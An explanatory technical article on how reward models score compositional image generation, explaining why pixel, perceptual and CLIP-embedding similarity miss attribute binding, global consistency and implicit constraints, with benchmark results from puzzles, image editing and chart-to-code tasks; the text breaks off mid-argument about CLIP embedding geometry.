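# Reward models for compositional generation: why local similarity fails and how global and implicit constraints can be scored

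## What does a reward model score, and what makes a task compositional?

A reward model scores the output of a generative model. In image generation, the generator turns a written description, the prompt, into a picture. It usually starts from random noise, so the same prompt yields a different picture each time, some of which fit the prompt better than others. The reward model takes the prompt and one picture and returns a single number. Developers use this score to choose among finished pictures or to train the generator to produce higher-scoring ones.

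A reward model's score is usually written r(x, c), where c is the prompt, x is the output and r is a real number. In an editing task, c also includes the source picture. Su, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling*, want the score to reflect both whether the picture matches the prompt and whether people find it attractive. Nobody can tell from the score alone which of the two changed it.

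### Choosing outputs and training on the score

Best-of-n selection is the simpler use. The generator produces n candidates x₁, …, xₙ for one prompt, the reward model scores each of them, and the user keeps the top one:

x* = argmax r(xᵢ, c), over i = 1, …, n

Diffusion models generate an image by starting from noise and removing it in steps. *Inference-Time Scaling for Diffusion Models beyond Scaling Denoising Steps* (2025) describes best-of-n for these models as a random search over starting noises, which draws many, generates an image from each, and keeps the one that scores highest. Lin (2024), in *VQAScore*, reranked only three candidates from OpenAI's DALL-E 3, while Su and colleagues used up to fifty with faster generators. More candidates raise the chance of a high-scoring image but require more computation. This trade-off motivates the search methods in *Rethinking Test Time Scaling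 for Flow-Matching Generative Models* (2025).

If a generator gets a certain prompt right one time in ten, a batch of ten contains at least one correct picture about 65% of the time, and a batch of fifty more than 99% of the time. These figures are upper limits on how often selection can succeed, because the user gets a correct picture only if the reward model scores it above every wrong one. A bigger batch also contains more wrong pictures that might score well.

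Reinforcement learning changes the generator itself. Write p₀ for the original generator and p for the one in training. Training looks for the p that maximises

E[ r(x, c) ] − β · KL( p(·|c) ‖ p₀(·|c) )

The first term is the average reward over the training prompts and over the pictures that p produces for them. The second term is a penalty for drifting away from the original. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when both generators produce every picture with the same probability, and it grows as they diverge. The constant β sets the price of the drift. Ouyang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment of Diffusion Model and Flow Matching for Text-to-Image Generation*, write out the exact solution:

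p*(x|c) = p₀(x|c) · exp( r(x, c) / β ) / Z(c)

Here Z(c) only rescales the probabilities so that they sum to one. Ideal training therefore reweights each picture's probability under the original generator by its exponentiated reward. Suppose the original generator produces two pictures equally often, and one scores one point higher. With β = 0.5, the trained generator produces the higher-scoring picture about 7.4 times as often as the other. With β = 0.1, the ratio is about 22,000. Real training only approximates this optimum, but it also shifts probability toward higher-scoring pictures. The formula favors the higher-scoring picture whether or not it is actually better.

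### Preference pairs

Many reward models get their scores from human comparisons. An annotator sees two pictures made from the same prompt and picks one. The winner x_w and the loser x_l form a preference pair, and the Bradley–Terry model, a 1952 formula for paired comparisons, converts the gap between their scores into a probability:

P(x_w beats x_l) = σ( r(x_w, c) − r(x_l, c) ), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

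The training loss is −log of that probability, averaged over all pairs. If the winner scores two points above the loser, its predicted win probability is 0.88 and the loss for that pair is 0.13. If it scores two points below, the loss is 2.13. The loss depends only on the gap between the scores, so adding a constant to every score for one prompt doesn't change it, and comparisons of scores across prompts mean little.

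The data sets are large. Ma, Shui and colleagues (2025) assembled 1.17 million comparisons for *HPSv3*, many with 9 to 19 annotators per pair, and told annotators to weigh aesthetics, similarity to the prompt and overall coherence. The label records which picture annotators preferred but not why.

### The main families of score

A score need not come from preference data. The oldest family of scores measures pixel error, the average squared difference (MSE) between the output and a target picture. Engineers often report it as peak signal-to-noise ratio, PSNR = 10 · log₁₀(L² / MSE), where L is the largest possible pixel value, 255 in an ordinary 8-bit image (survey, *Text to Image Generation and Editing*, 2025). Perceptual distance compares a neural network's internal activations instead of pixels. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric* (Zhang, Isola and colleagues,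 2018) introduced the best-known version, LPIPS, partly because blurring greatly changes how a picture looks but barely changes its squared error.

Both of these need a target picture, so they work for restoration and some kinds of editing. They are poorly suited to generating images from text, because a prompt usually has many correct renderings rather than a single target.

Embedding similarity can score an output without a target to compare it with. CLIP, a pair of networks trained on 400 million images and their captions, encodes a picture as one vector and a text as another. Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues (2021) designed CLIPScore to grade captions for a fixed image, but people who evaluate generators use it to grade images for a fixed caption. The score is 2.5 times the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, with negative values set to zero. Lin warns that CLIP can ignore word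 order.

Another approach is to question a vision-language model (VLM), which takes an image and text as input and outputs text. Lin's VQAScore is the probability that a VLM answers "Yes" when asked whether the image shows what the prompt describes. Other methods first split the prompt into smaller questions. The remaining family is learned preference scores such as HPSv3, which are made by fitting a pretrained network (a VLM in HPSv3's case) to preference pairs, as described above.

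### Two white mugs in front of a black kettle

A prompt is compositional when its meaning depends on how its parts fit together as well as on which parts appear. "A brown dog and a black cat" and "a black dog and a brown cat" contain the same words but call for different pictures. *GenEval 2* (Kamath, Chang and colleagues, 2025) gives that example and also provides a way to count the parts, which it calls atoms. Each object, attribute, relation or number is an atom, but "a" and "and" are not. "Three pink pigs" has three atoms, and "three pink pigs jumping over a sheep" has five.

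By the same rule, the prompt "two white mugs in front of a black kettle" has six: two, white, mugs, in front of, black, kettle. A sharp, well-lit photograph of two black mugs in front of a white kettle doesn't match this prompt, but how wrong it is depends on how one checks it.

| Atom | Is it somewhere in the wrong picture? | Is it where the prompt puts it? |
|---|---|---|
| two | yes | yes |
| white | yes, on the kettle | no, the mugs are black |
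| mugs | yes | yes |
| in front of | yes | yes |
| black | yes, on the mugs | no, the kettle is white |
| kettle | yes | yes |

The picture scores six out of six on a checklist of ingredients. It still scores four out of six, or 0.67, on a checklist that ties each colour to its object, even though a customer who ordered white mugs would reject the picture. It scores zero on a test of the whole prompt. Matching each attribute to its object is called attribute binding, and the colour swap is its standard failure.

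The last two ways of marking correspond to two statistics common in this field. Atom-level correctness is the share of atoms that a generator renders correctly. Prompt-level correctness is the share of prompts for which it renders every atom correctly. Kamath and colleagues had people check each atom in pictures from eight generators. Qwen-Image did best when a language model had expanded its prompts, with 85.3% of atoms correct but only 35.8% of prompts.

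Most of that gap comes from multiplying the chances of getting each atom right. The benchmark has equal numbers of prompts at every length from three to ten atoms. If each atom were right 85.3% of the time, independently of the others, about 38% of prompts would be entirely right, close to what the annotators found. That assumption is a simplification, because atoms differ a lot in difficulty. Qwen-Image got specific objects right 99% of the time but their relative positions only 60% of the time. Short prompts are no longer much of a test. On the original GenEval benchmark, whose prompts involve at most two kinds of object, human annotators marked 96.7% of the pictures from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image as correct.

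### Conditions that the prompt leaves out

All six atoms above are explicit constraints, conditions written in the prompt. An implicit constraint is not written in the prompt but follows from it through logic, arithmetic, physics or common knowledge.

Suppose the prompt also puts a mirror on the wall behind the kettle, angled so that it reflects the kettle. The prompt doesn't mention a reflected kettle, but optics constrains how it must look. It has to be black, and its shape and position have to be consistent with the real kettle. It also has to appear in front of the reflected mugs, because the real kettle is closer to the mirror than the mugs are. A checker that applied "mugs in front of kettle" to the mirror region would reject a correct picture.

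In *Fill My Mirror*, Basson, Vainer and colleagues (2026) blanked out the mirror in existing scenes and had image models fill the gap. Two general-purpose models, FLUX.1 Fill and Qwen-Image-Edit, typically produced attractive reflections that did not line up with the room. Basson and colleagues trace the difficulty to geometry. Changing the orientation by five degrees barely alters how a brick wall looks but substantially changes what a mirror shows, so a model that has only learned how mirrors tend to look has little basis for predicting a particular reflection. In the synthetic benchmark they used, the visible scene determined only 15% of the mirror's pixels on average. The rest reflected things outside the frame, where many different fillings are acceptable, so a fair scorer has to know which part of the mirror the visible scene determines.

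The mirror is also a case of global consistency, which means agreement between distant parts of one output, or between several images or frames, that can't be judged from any one part. Even if the reflected kettle is white, a crop of the real kettle and a crop of the mirror each look fine, and the fault shows only when the two are compared. Similarly, a second picture of the same kitchen from another angle has to show the kettle with the same colour and spout.

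Global consistency and implicitness often occur together, but they are different properties. Whether a constraint is explicit or implicit depends on where the condition comes from, while global consistency concerns where in the output the evidence lies. Some explicit constraints therefore need a global check. *GenOlympiad* (Hu, Bell and Zheng, 2026) includes a prompt for a compass on a boat whose needle points at the setting sun. The prompt states the condition, but a checker has to extend the line of the needle across the picture and see whether it meets the sun. Another prompt requires 23 dice that sum to 131. The total is explicit, but the generator has to work out the individual faces. Since 23 sixes make 138, those faces must fall short of all sixes by exactly seven pips in total.

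Hu and colleagues collected 801 such prompts, and current generators do poorly on them. Under strict scoring, which requires every hard condition in a prompt to be met, the best text-to-image model, Google's Nano Banana Pro, scored 23.9 out of 100, and OpenAI's GPT-Image-2.5 scored 14.9. GPT-6 Astra, a language model that wrote code to draw each scene, scored 40.5, but its pictures were less attractive.

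One of their comparisons bears on the difference between explicit and implicit constraints. They had a language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, rewrite the prompts before GPT-Image-2.5 drew them. On prompts that require a hidden computation, such as the dice, the strict score rose from 6.5 to 55.8. On spatial and three-dimensional reasoning, it fell from 18.4 to 12.5. The image model could probably often draw the right dice once the prompt described the faces, and working out the faces had probably been the larger obstacle. Perspective is harder to describe in words, and rewriting the prompts did not help there.

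## Why can an output be close to the target and still be wrong?

In the compass example, the needle has to point at the setting sun. Suppose a developer uses one correct picture as the target, and a generator returns an exact copy except that the needle points the other way. Nearly every pixel matches, but the picture fails the prompt. The usual similarity scores average over many small parts, so one decisive error barely changes them. A separate difficulty is that the prompt allows countless correct pictures, and most of them look nothing like the target.

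### A small error in a large average

For an output x and a target y, the mean squared error is

MSE(x, y) = (1/N) · Σᵢ (xᵢ − yᵢ)²

N is the number of pixel values. If the values run from 0 to 1, the largest possible value L is 1, and PSNR becomes −10 · log₁₀(MSE), in decibels (dB). A higher PSNR is better, and each extra 10 dB means the MSE is ten times smaller.

If reversing the needle changes 0.2% of the pixel values by 0.5 each, the mean squared error is 0.002 × 0.5² = 0.0005, a PSNR of about 33 dB. Brightening the correct picture by 0.1 everywhere gives an error of 0.1² = 0.01, or 20 dB. The brightened picture still satisfies the prompt, but its error is twenty times as large, so best-of-n selection by PSNR would keep the picture whose compass points away from the sun.

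When a score is the average of N parts, each scored between 0 and 1, changing one part moves the score by at most 1/N, even if that change breaks a rule and makes the whole output invalid. One wrong cell in a finished 9×9 Sudoku leaves 80 of 81 cells correct, an accuracy of 98.8%, but the grid is invalid because the wrong digit repeats one already in its row, column and 3×3 block. A pass mark of 99% would reject this grid but accept a 16×16 grid with one wrong cell, which has an accuracy of 99.6%.

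### What SSIM and LPIPS repair

Structural similarity, or SSIM, slides a small window over both pictures and compares the mean brightness μ, the variance σ² and the covariance σₓᵧ inside it:

SSIM = [ (2μₓμᵧ + C₁)(2σₓᵧ + C₂) ] / [ (μₓ² + μᵧ² + C₁)(σₓ² + σᵧ² + C₂) ]

C₁ and C₂ are small constants that keep the denominator away from zero. Identical windows score 1, and the score for the whole picture is the average over all windows. Brightening a picture evenly changes the means but not the variances or covariance. In a window whose mean goes from 0.5 to 0.6, SSIM is still 0.98, which removes most of the unfair penalty on the brightened compass.

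SSIM does little to solve the needle problem. In a picture of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels, a needle 200 pixels long and 10 wide covers the 0.2% assumed above. If the windows are 11 pixels across, about 0.4% of them touch the needle. Even if SSIM were zero in all of those, the average would be above 0.99, and the wrong picture would still get the higher score.

*AffectDelta* (2026), a paper on editing the emotion of an image, writes out LPIPS, the distance between a neural network's activations for the two pictures:

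LPIPS(x, y) = Σₗ 1/(HₗWₗ) · Σₕ,w ‖ ωₗ ⊙ ( fₗ(x)ₕ,w − fₗ(y)ₕ,w ) ‖²

Here fₗ(x)ₕ,w is the normalised list of activations at layer l and position (h, w), Hₗ and Wₗ are the layer's height and width, and ωₗ holds a learned weight for each channel that multiplies the channel's difference. Activations in deeper layers depend on larger patches of the picture, so LPIPS is sensitive to textures and shapes that squared error treats as scattered pixel differences. But LPIPS still averages over positions, through the factor 1/(HₗWₗ), and its network was not trained to determine whether a needle lines up with a sun.

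A strict enough threshold can turn similarity into a test of correctness. *TACIT Benchmark* (Medeiros, 2026), a collection of 6,000 visual puzzles, uses SSIM to score two of its ten tasks. One task is to produce the missing tile in a pattern, which requires an SSIM of at least 0.997. The other is to draw a solid given its front, top and side views, which requires at least 0.99999. At that level, the output must be nearly identical to the target image, so a generator that drew the right solid with slightly softer edges would probably fail.

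### One target, many correct answers

The drawing task also has the second difficulty. Medeiros makes the task harder by allowing cases where several solids could fit the same three views, but the check compares the answer with only one stored picture. A model that drew another valid solid would get no credit.

In ordinary image generation, a prompt usually has many correct outputs, and the reference image shows only one. *Hands-off Image Editing* (2025) gives the example of a request for a black teddy bear, which any black teddy bear would satisfy, though the one in the reference picture has a particular shape. A blank Sudoku grid is an extreme case. If we take any valid solution as the target and replace every 1 with a 2, every 2 with a 3, and so on, with 9 becoming 1, the new grid is also valid, but no cell matches the target. Its cell accuracy is 0%, compared with 98.8% for the invalid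 grid above.

Squared error causes a related problem when a model is trained to minimize it. Suppose a maze has two equally common correct routes, so a pixel that lies on only one of them is 1 half the time and 0 the other half. A model that must output a single value for that pixel has an expected error of 0.5 if it outputs 0 or 1, but only 0.25 if it outputs 0.5. It therefore minimizes its expected error by drawing both routes at half strength, which doesn't solve the maze. Diffusion models are also trained with squared error, but on the noise to remove at each step. In principle, this lets them settle on one route as the image forms.

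### Puzzles that a program can mark

Puzzles are useful test cases because a program can check their rules directly. To grade a maze solution, Medeiros's program finds the blue pixels of the drawn path, assigns them to grid cells, and checks that the path starts and ends in the right places, stays on open cells and never jumps. Any valid route passes. *MMGR* (2025) describes a similar checker that looks for overlaps between the path and the walls, with a small tolerance for blurred edges.

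*Probing Visual Planning in Image Editing Models* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) measures both pixel error and whether the solution is correct. It tests image editors on 2,800 mazes and 350 Queens puzzles, which require one queen in each row, column and coloured region, with no two touching. The pass score is the share of the solution that appears in the picture minus the share of the drawn answer that deviates from the solution, with a floor of zero, so only an exact match earns full marks. Three people checked samples and agreed with the automatic marking 98% of the time.

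| Puzzle | Model | Pixel error in solution cells (%) | Pixel error elsewhere (%) | Pass score, first attempt (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queens | Bagel | 8.94 | 1.22 | 0.00 |
| Queens | Bagel, fine-tuned | 6.05 | 0.63 | 14.29 |
| Queens | Nano Banana Pro | 9.10 | 1.62 | 30.35 |
| Mazes | Bagel | 11.64 | 5.84 | 0.00 |
| Mazes | GPT-Image-1 | 41.16 | 52.76 | 5.40 |

Bagel, an open model, has a slightly lower pixel error than Nano Banana Pro on Queens but passes none of the puzzles. On mazes, its error is much lower than GPT-Image-1's, but it again passes none. The fine-tuned Bagel has the lowest errors of all on Queens, but its pass score of 14.29% is less than half of Nano Banana Pro's. It was trained only on 4×4 boards and failed to generalise to larger ones. Its score comes from the 4×4 boards, which it solved perfectly and which make up one seventh of the test.

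These are averages for whole models, so differences in drawing style also affect the pixel errors. A model that repaints the board in a slightly different shade adds error in every cell. Still, ranking models by pixel error would have put the wrong one first on both puzzles. The errors on big mazes also fit the argument about averages. Zhou and colleagues found that a fine-tuned Bagel often drew the path perfectly near the start and the finish, but the two stretches didn't meet in the middle.

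In *Video Models Can Reason with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked video models to solve mazes and two other puzzles on screen, with 1,000 test cases each. They used F1 to measure overlap with a reference solution. F1 is high only when a video reproduces most of the reference and draws little else. They also measured how often a video succeeded, meaning that it obeyed the rules and reached the goal. On mazes, OpenAI's Sora 2 and Kling V3 had similar F1 scores, 16.5 and 19.2, but Sora 2 succeeded 3.1% of the time and Kling V3 succeeded 23.5% of the time.

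Their training runs are better evidence because they start from the same model. In FlowFree, one of the puzzles, the solver joins pairs of coloured dots with paths that fill the grid and never cross. After five rounds of imitating solution videos, the model had an F1 of 42.4 and solved 2.4% of the puzzles. Another five rounds brought it to 42.8 and 2.5%. When Zhu and colleagues instead used one round of reinforcement learning with rewards computed from the rules, the success rate more than tripled to 7.9%, while F1, which measures overlap, rose only to 44.0.

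A strict rule check can be a poor training signal when a model rarely succeeds. When Zhu and colleagues rewarded only complete success, the maze model improved from 66.1% to 72.9% over 1,000 steps, but the FlowFree model went only from 2.4% to 2.5%. Almost all of the FlowFree model's attempts failed and earned zero, so training had little to compare. The FlowFree reward that worked gave partial credit for valid paths, unchanged endpoints, connected colours and a filled grid. It is also a weighted sum, but its terms measure progress on the rules rather than the video's similarity to the reference.

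### Diffusion models and rules between parts

If breaking a rule barely changes the squared error, a generator trained on squared error might never learn the rule. Wewer, Pogodzinski and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Spatial Reasoning with Denoising Models*, using images of Sudokus made of handwritten digits. The training set came from a million valid grids. At test time the models filled in blank cells, and a digit classifier read the result so that a program could check it. A standard diffusion model completed 99.4% of grids correctly when at most 27 cells were blank, but only 0.8% when 55 or more were blank, although the individual digits still looked like good handwriting. Wewer and colleagues describe the model as falling back on superficial solutions that keep the pixel error low enough.

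The results of their own remedy complicate that diagnosis. They trained another network, still mainly to minimise squared error on noise, but with a different noise level in each cell. The trained network solved 1.0% of the hard grids when it filled in all the cells at once, but 51.6% when it filled them in one after another, starting with the cell that had the lowest predicted uncertainty. So a pixel-wise loss doesn't prevent a network from learning a global rule, and much of the failure came from the order of generation.

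*Can Diffusion Models Learn Hidden Inter-Feature Rules Behind Images?* (Han, Han and colleagues, 2025) studies rules that resemble those of real scenes. In one of its four tasks, each 32-by-32-pixel picture shows a sun, a pole and the pole's shadow. The coarse rule puts the sun and the shadow on opposite sides of the pole. The fine rule puts the sun, the top of the pole and the tip of the shadow on one straight line, which fixes the shadow's length. Every training picture obeyed both rules. Of 2,000 generated pictures, about 30% lacked a recognisable sun, pole or shadow. Among the rest, all but one followed the coarse rule, but only ten came within 1% of satisfying the fine one.

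A tolerance of 1% is harsh for a picture 32 pixels wide, since one extra pixel lengthens a ten-pixel shadow by 10%. R² is a fairer summary, and equals 1 when the measured lengths follow the rule exactly. It was 0.85 for the shadows and 0.57 in a task about the sizes of two touching circles. The model had learned roughly how the parts relate, and the average pixel error would be nearly the same for its pictures as for exact ones.

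Han and colleagues also prove that, in the network they analyse, the training objective leaves a constant error in such rules. But that network processes each patch of the picture with its own set of neurons and no input from the other patches, so it could not coordinate two patches under any objective. The proof therefore has limited bearing on real generators, which mix information from the whole picture. The experiments are better evidence. In one that is also relevant to reward models, a classifier trained specifically to distinguish pictures that follow the fine rule from pictures that follow only the coarse one was right just 60% to 80% of the time.

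Newer generators still struggle with many such tasks. Zhao, Song and Wang (2026), in *GenPuzzle*, tested three of them on 2,005 puzzles. Since pixel similarity would penalise alternative solutions, they checked Sudokus and picture-logic grids with a program and scored the rest using a vision-language model with a detailed marking scheme. ByteDance's Seedream 5.0 Pro came first overall with 40.57 out of 100. It scored 96.15 on Sudokus, though these were only 4×4 grids, and 10.67 on matchstick sums, where the solver has to correct an equation by moving a set number of sticks. The generators often drew a true equation with the wrong number of sticks.

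### Edits that change nothing

Image editing has two conflicting goals. According to the survey *Instruction-based Image Editing* (2026), the editor should follow the instruction while preserving everything outside the edited region. Researchers often measure preservation by comparing the output with the source image. *What We Talk About When We Talk About Emotion Editing* (2026) defines two such scores, CLIP-I and DINO-I, as the cosine similarity between the encodings of the source and the output. CLIP-I uses CLIP's image encoder, and DINO-I uses DINO, a network trained to encode images without captions. An editor that ignores the instruction and returns the source unchanged gets a perfect 1 on both.

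Comparing the output with a correct edit instead of the source doesn't necessarily solve this. Suppose the instruction is to turn the black kettle behind the two mugs red. The kettle fills 3% of the picture, and the correct edit changes its pixel values by 0.3. The unedited source then has a mean squared error of 0.03 × 0.3² = 0.0027, or a PSNR of 25.7 dB. Another editor makes the kettle red but also shifts every value in the picture by 0.06. Its error is 0.0036, or 24.4 dB, so it scores worse than the unedited source even though it made the requested change.

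*h-Edit* (2025) reports that methods that leave the image unchanged can match or beat successful edits on CLIP similarity, even though that score compares the output with a description of the desired result. The attribute to be changed is often a small part of the description, so an accidental change elsewhere can lower the score much more than a correct edit raises it. In the paper's comparison, PnP Inversion scored higher than two methods that were better at difficult edits. A structural distance computed with DINO penalized some correct edits. It covers the whole image, so replacing a background gave a poor score even when the editor had kept everything else intact.

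*MADI* (2025) notes that DINO scores are typically very high for edits to a small region and lower for changes to the background or the whole image. The average score on a mixed test set therefore depends partly on how many small edits the set contains.

One common fix is directional similarity, the cosine between the change in the image encoding from source to output and the change in the text encoding from the old description to the new one. An untouched source has no change to compare, so it gets no credit. Another fix is to require each picture to meet both goals before averaging. If half the outputs are untouched copies and the other half have the right edit on a ruined background, average preservation looks decent and half the edits succeed, but no picture is usable. *What We Talk About When We Talk About Emotion Editing* therefore uses each picture's own preservation score to calculate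 joint success.

### Code: similar text and working programs

With computer code, running the program largely settles whether it is correct. Researchers nevertheless used to grade generated code by its overlap with a reference solution, often with BLEU, a score borrowed from machine translation. BLEU takes the share of the output's single tokens that also occur in the reference, does the same for runs of two, three and four tokens, and combines the four shares:

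BLEU = B · (p₁ · p₂ · p₃ · p₄)^(1/4)

B penalizes outputs that are too short. Suppose a reference function has 20 tokens and the output differs in one, a minus sign in place of a plus somewhere in the middle. The four shares are 19/20, 17/19, 15/18 and 13/17, and BLEU is 0.86, but the output function returns wrong answers almost every time. A correct function with other variable names and a different kind of loop could score far lower.

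*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), which introduced OpenAI's Codex model, found that generated programs certain to disagree with the reference on some input often had higher BLEU scores than programs that behaved identically to it. The paper instead used unit tests, which run a program on chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. Unit tests accept a correct solution however it is written, but they can miss a bug that none of the chosen inputs triggers.

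### Code that draws a picture

In some tasks, a model must write code that reproduces a given image of a chart, table or drawing. An average similarity score can still hide a small error that makes the output wrong, even though similarity should suit these tasks because many programs can draw the same chart but there is only one correct image to compare with.

*Visual-ERM* (Liu, Ding and colleagues, 2026) shows a generated chart whose DINO similarity to the original is above 0.99, although its colour bar, the positions of its bubbles and its vertical axis are wrong. Image encoders like DINO learn to ignore small shifts because these rarely change what a photograph depicts, but moving a point in a chart changes the data. Comparing the code instead of the picture can also give a wrong output a high score. A generated table scored 0.92 on TEDS, which compares the tree structure of two tables'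 markup, although its headers and some of its numbers were wrong.

They then trained the same 8-billion-parameter model with different rewards. The figures are averages over several benchmarks, and higher is better.

| Reward used in training | Charts | Tables |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 69.6 | 76.8 |
| DINO similarity | 76.1 | 65.3 |
| TEDS | – | 74.8 |
| Visual-ERM | 78.0 | 79.5 |

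On charts, a reward based on plain image similarity raised scores by 6.5 points, compared with 8.4 for the best reward. Some of that gain may come from code that runs more often, since the share of working programs rose from 82.2% to 90.8% on one of the two chart tests. On tables, the same kind of reward made results much worse. Liu and colleagues attribute the difference to tables consisting almost entirely of exact text and layout, which DINO encodes poorly.

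Visual-ERM is a vision-language reward model that compares the original with the rendered output and lists the differences, with a location and severity for each. The reward falls as the total severity rises, and code that renders earns a separate bonus. The reward is still a sum over errors, but it weights each error by severity instead of by how many pixels it covers. The lists are far from complete. On 1,335 image pairs with expert-checked labels, Visual-ERM's strict F1 for finding the differences was 42.1, against 29.5 for a general model almost thirty times its size.

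Other papers disagree about how far to trust similarity for charts. *UniCoder* (2026) rejects the two usual kinds of score, arguing that CLIP-style scores reward a chart for copying the colours and layout even when the data points are wrong, and that pixel scores penalise correct code for rendering differences too small to see. *Chart2SVG* (2026), which turns chart images into editable vector drawings, rewards SSIM, PSNR and the overlap of the drawn shapes because a small geometric error can alter the data. The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because shape overlap leaves out the blank background, so a misplaced bar counts for much more than it would in an average over the whole image.

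Many systems combine several signals. *RefineSVG* (2026) adds up pixel error, DINO similarity and a reward for short code, but if the code is missing or fails to render, a fixed penalty replaces the whole visual score. *MM-ReCoder* (2026) runs the chart program and reads exact values for the chart type, layout, text and colours from the plotting library. It then adds a vision-language model's judgement of qualities these values don't capture.

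### Where closeness is the right target

For some tasks, the target is the only correct answer. A compressed photograph should decode to the original, and a denoised one should match the clean scene. In these cases, the harm from small errors spread over the picture depends mostly on their size, so PSNR, SSIM or LPIPS is reasonable to optimise. The choice of metric still matters, because PSNR is based on squared error, which favours blurred output where noise has destroyed detail.

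Closeness to the source is also useful for scoring image edits when the score covers only the unedited region or the task calls for keeping the source's look. *SPECTRA* (2026) reports LPIPS against the source only when retaining its appearance is part of the task. Pixel error can also catch faults that a rule check misses. In the puzzle tests by Zhou and colleagues, the program and the human markers rarely disagreed, but some disagreements came from pictures in which the model had drawn the solution too faintly or altered the rest of the board. The separate pixel errors helped to expose these faults.

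## Why does embedding similarity confuse which object has which attribute?

CLIPScore needs no target picture, but it is weak at attribute binding. For the prompt "two white mugs in front of a black kettle", it typically gives a picture of two black mugs in front of a white kettle almost the same score as a correct picture.

### Two encoders and one cosine

CLIP maps a picture x to a vector i(x) and a prompt c to a vector t(c). Both vectors have length 1, so the cosine used in CLIPScore is their dot product i(x) · t(c), the sum of the products of matching entries.

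The image encoder runs separately from the text encoder and has no access to the prompt, so it can't single out the mugs' colour when the prompt mentions it. It has to fit everything a prompt might mention into one list of numbers, which is 512 numbers long in the ViT-B/32 version. VQAScore avoids this restriction because its model processes the image and the question together.

Lo (2026), in *The Limits of Binding in Dual Encoders*, defines a binding margin for a caption c and its swapped version c′. For a picture x that matches c, it is

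M = i(x) · ( t(c) − t(c′) )

The right caption scores higher when M is positive. Since i(x) has length 1, M can't exceed the distance between t(c) and t(c′). Lo measured that distance in 18 text encoders, using 675 combinations of two objects and two colours. For ViT-B/32 it averaged 0.237, which corresponds to a cosine of about 0.97 between the two captions. M reaches even this small value only if the image vector points exactly along the difference between the caption vectors.

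An encoder that ignored word order would give both captions the same vector, making the margin zero. Researchers call this bag-of-words behaviour. An encoder needs some grammar to avoid it, because "two white mugs and a black kettle" and "a black kettle and two white mugs" should have nearly the same vector, while "two black mugs and a white kettle" has the same words and should have a different one. Lo derives an upper bound on the distance between swapped captions, given how close each stays to a plain list of the same words. All 18 encoders reached only 25% to 35% of that bound, so the need to keep paraphrases together doesn't explain why the gap is so small.

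A reward model compares pictures for a fixed prompt, so the relevant quantity is t(c) · ( i(x) − i(x′) ), where x′ is the picture with the colours swapped. Most tests instead compare two captions for one picture, because a false caption is much easier to produce than a matching false picture.

### Why contrastive training rarely forces the distinction

CLIP was trained on batches of 32,768 image-caption pairs. Its contrastive loss falls when each image scores higher with its own caption than with the other captions in the batch, and likewise for each caption. The caption for a photograph of white mugs and a black kettle therefore competes mostly with captions about things like dogs, beaches and football matches. An encoder that detects mugs and a kettle can rule out nearly all of them. It has to encode which object is white only if another caption in the batch has the same words in a different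 arrangement.

Lo puts a number on this for a simpler loss, which compares each true caption with one other caption. Let π be the share of comparisons in which the other caption is a deliberate swap, and π′ the share in which a random caption happens to contain the same words. Compared with a scorer that ignores pairing, a scorer that gets it right can lower the loss by at most

(π + π′) · log 2

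plus a term that shrinks exponentially as unrelated captions become easier to reject. If such a caption turns up once in 10,000 comparisons, the gain is at most about 0.00007, while pure guessing has a loss of 0.69. Even a scorer that reversed every binding would have only a slightly higher loss. CLIP compares each picture with thousands of captions at once, which raises the chance of meeting a swapped one, but unrelated captions still supply nearly all of the training signal.

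Another hypothesis, from *RA-ClipScore* (2026), is that the loss may strengthen the most prominent attribute in a scene and suppress the others because it makes captions compete for each picture.

One remedy is to add swapped captions to the training data. NegCLIP, a version of CLIP fine-tuned this way, came closest to Lo's ceiling among the 18 encoders, at 35%. The swapped captions may not be the only reason, because NegCLIP also differs from the other fine-tuned models in its training pictures and in how many of its weights changed.

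### Winoground and SugarCrepe

Each item in Winoground, a 2022 test, has two pictures and two captions that use the same words in a different order, such as "a mug in front of a kettle" and "a kettle in front of a mug". A model passes the text test if it picks the right caption for both pictures, the image test if it picks the right picture for both captions, and the group test if it passes both. Random scores pass these tests 25%, 25% and 16.7% of the time. The image test is closest to a reward model's job, and researchers also use Winoground on reward models trained from human preferences. Lo points out that some items require abilities other than binding, so a failure isn't always a binding failure.

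Each SugarCrepe item has one picture, a true caption and a false one. The seven kinds of false caption replace an object, attribute or relation, add an object or attribute, or swap two objects or two attributes. SugarCrepe uses fluent false captions because parts of an earlier test, ARO, used scrambled sentences that a model could reject as bad English without using the picture.

Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025), in *CLIP Behaves Like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-Modally but Not Uni-Modally*, report that ViT-B/32 chose the true caption 80% of the time when the false one replaced words, 73% when it added words, and 62% when it swapped words, compared with 50% for guessing. Only the swaps leave the set of words unchanged. Lo found that the average distance between true and false captions predicts which kinds of item are hard, with a correlation of 0.99 across 14 models.

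### The impossibility argument

Weak training suggests that better training would help. Kang, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Is CLIP ideal?*, argue that the fault lies in the geometry, and that no assignment of unit vectors compared by cosine could be right. They set four conditions:

1. Content: a picture scores higher with the objects it contains than with absent ones, and changing an attribute moves its vector less than changing the object.
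2. Attribute binding: a picture of a white mug and a black kettle has a different vector from one with the colours swapped.
3. Spatial relations: pictures with the same objects in different places have different vectors, and shared arrangements bring vectors closer.
4. Negation: "not a mug" scores low with pictures of mugs.

Their proofs start from the content condition and try to show that it rules out each of the others.

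The first lemma concerns a picture of two objects. Write m and k for the image vectors of a mug and a kettle, and S for the sum of the vectors of all M objects under consideration. The picture's vector v should have a high cosine with m and k and a low cosine with everything else, so Kang and colleagues choose the unit vector v that maximises

v · m + v · k − v · ( S − m − k ) = v · ( 2m + 2k − S )

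They then assume S is approximately zero. The best v points in the direction of m + k, so the embedding of the two-object picture is a superposition, the sum of the single-object vectors rescaled to length 1.

If k unrelated objects contribute equally to a sum, the cosine between the sum and any one of them is 1/√k, which is 0.71 for two objects and 0.35 for eight. Real photographs fit this at least roughly. Kang and colleagues found that the cosine between a photograph and the name of an object in it fell as the number of objects rose. Beyond six to eight objects, the cosine was about the same as for pictures of random noise.

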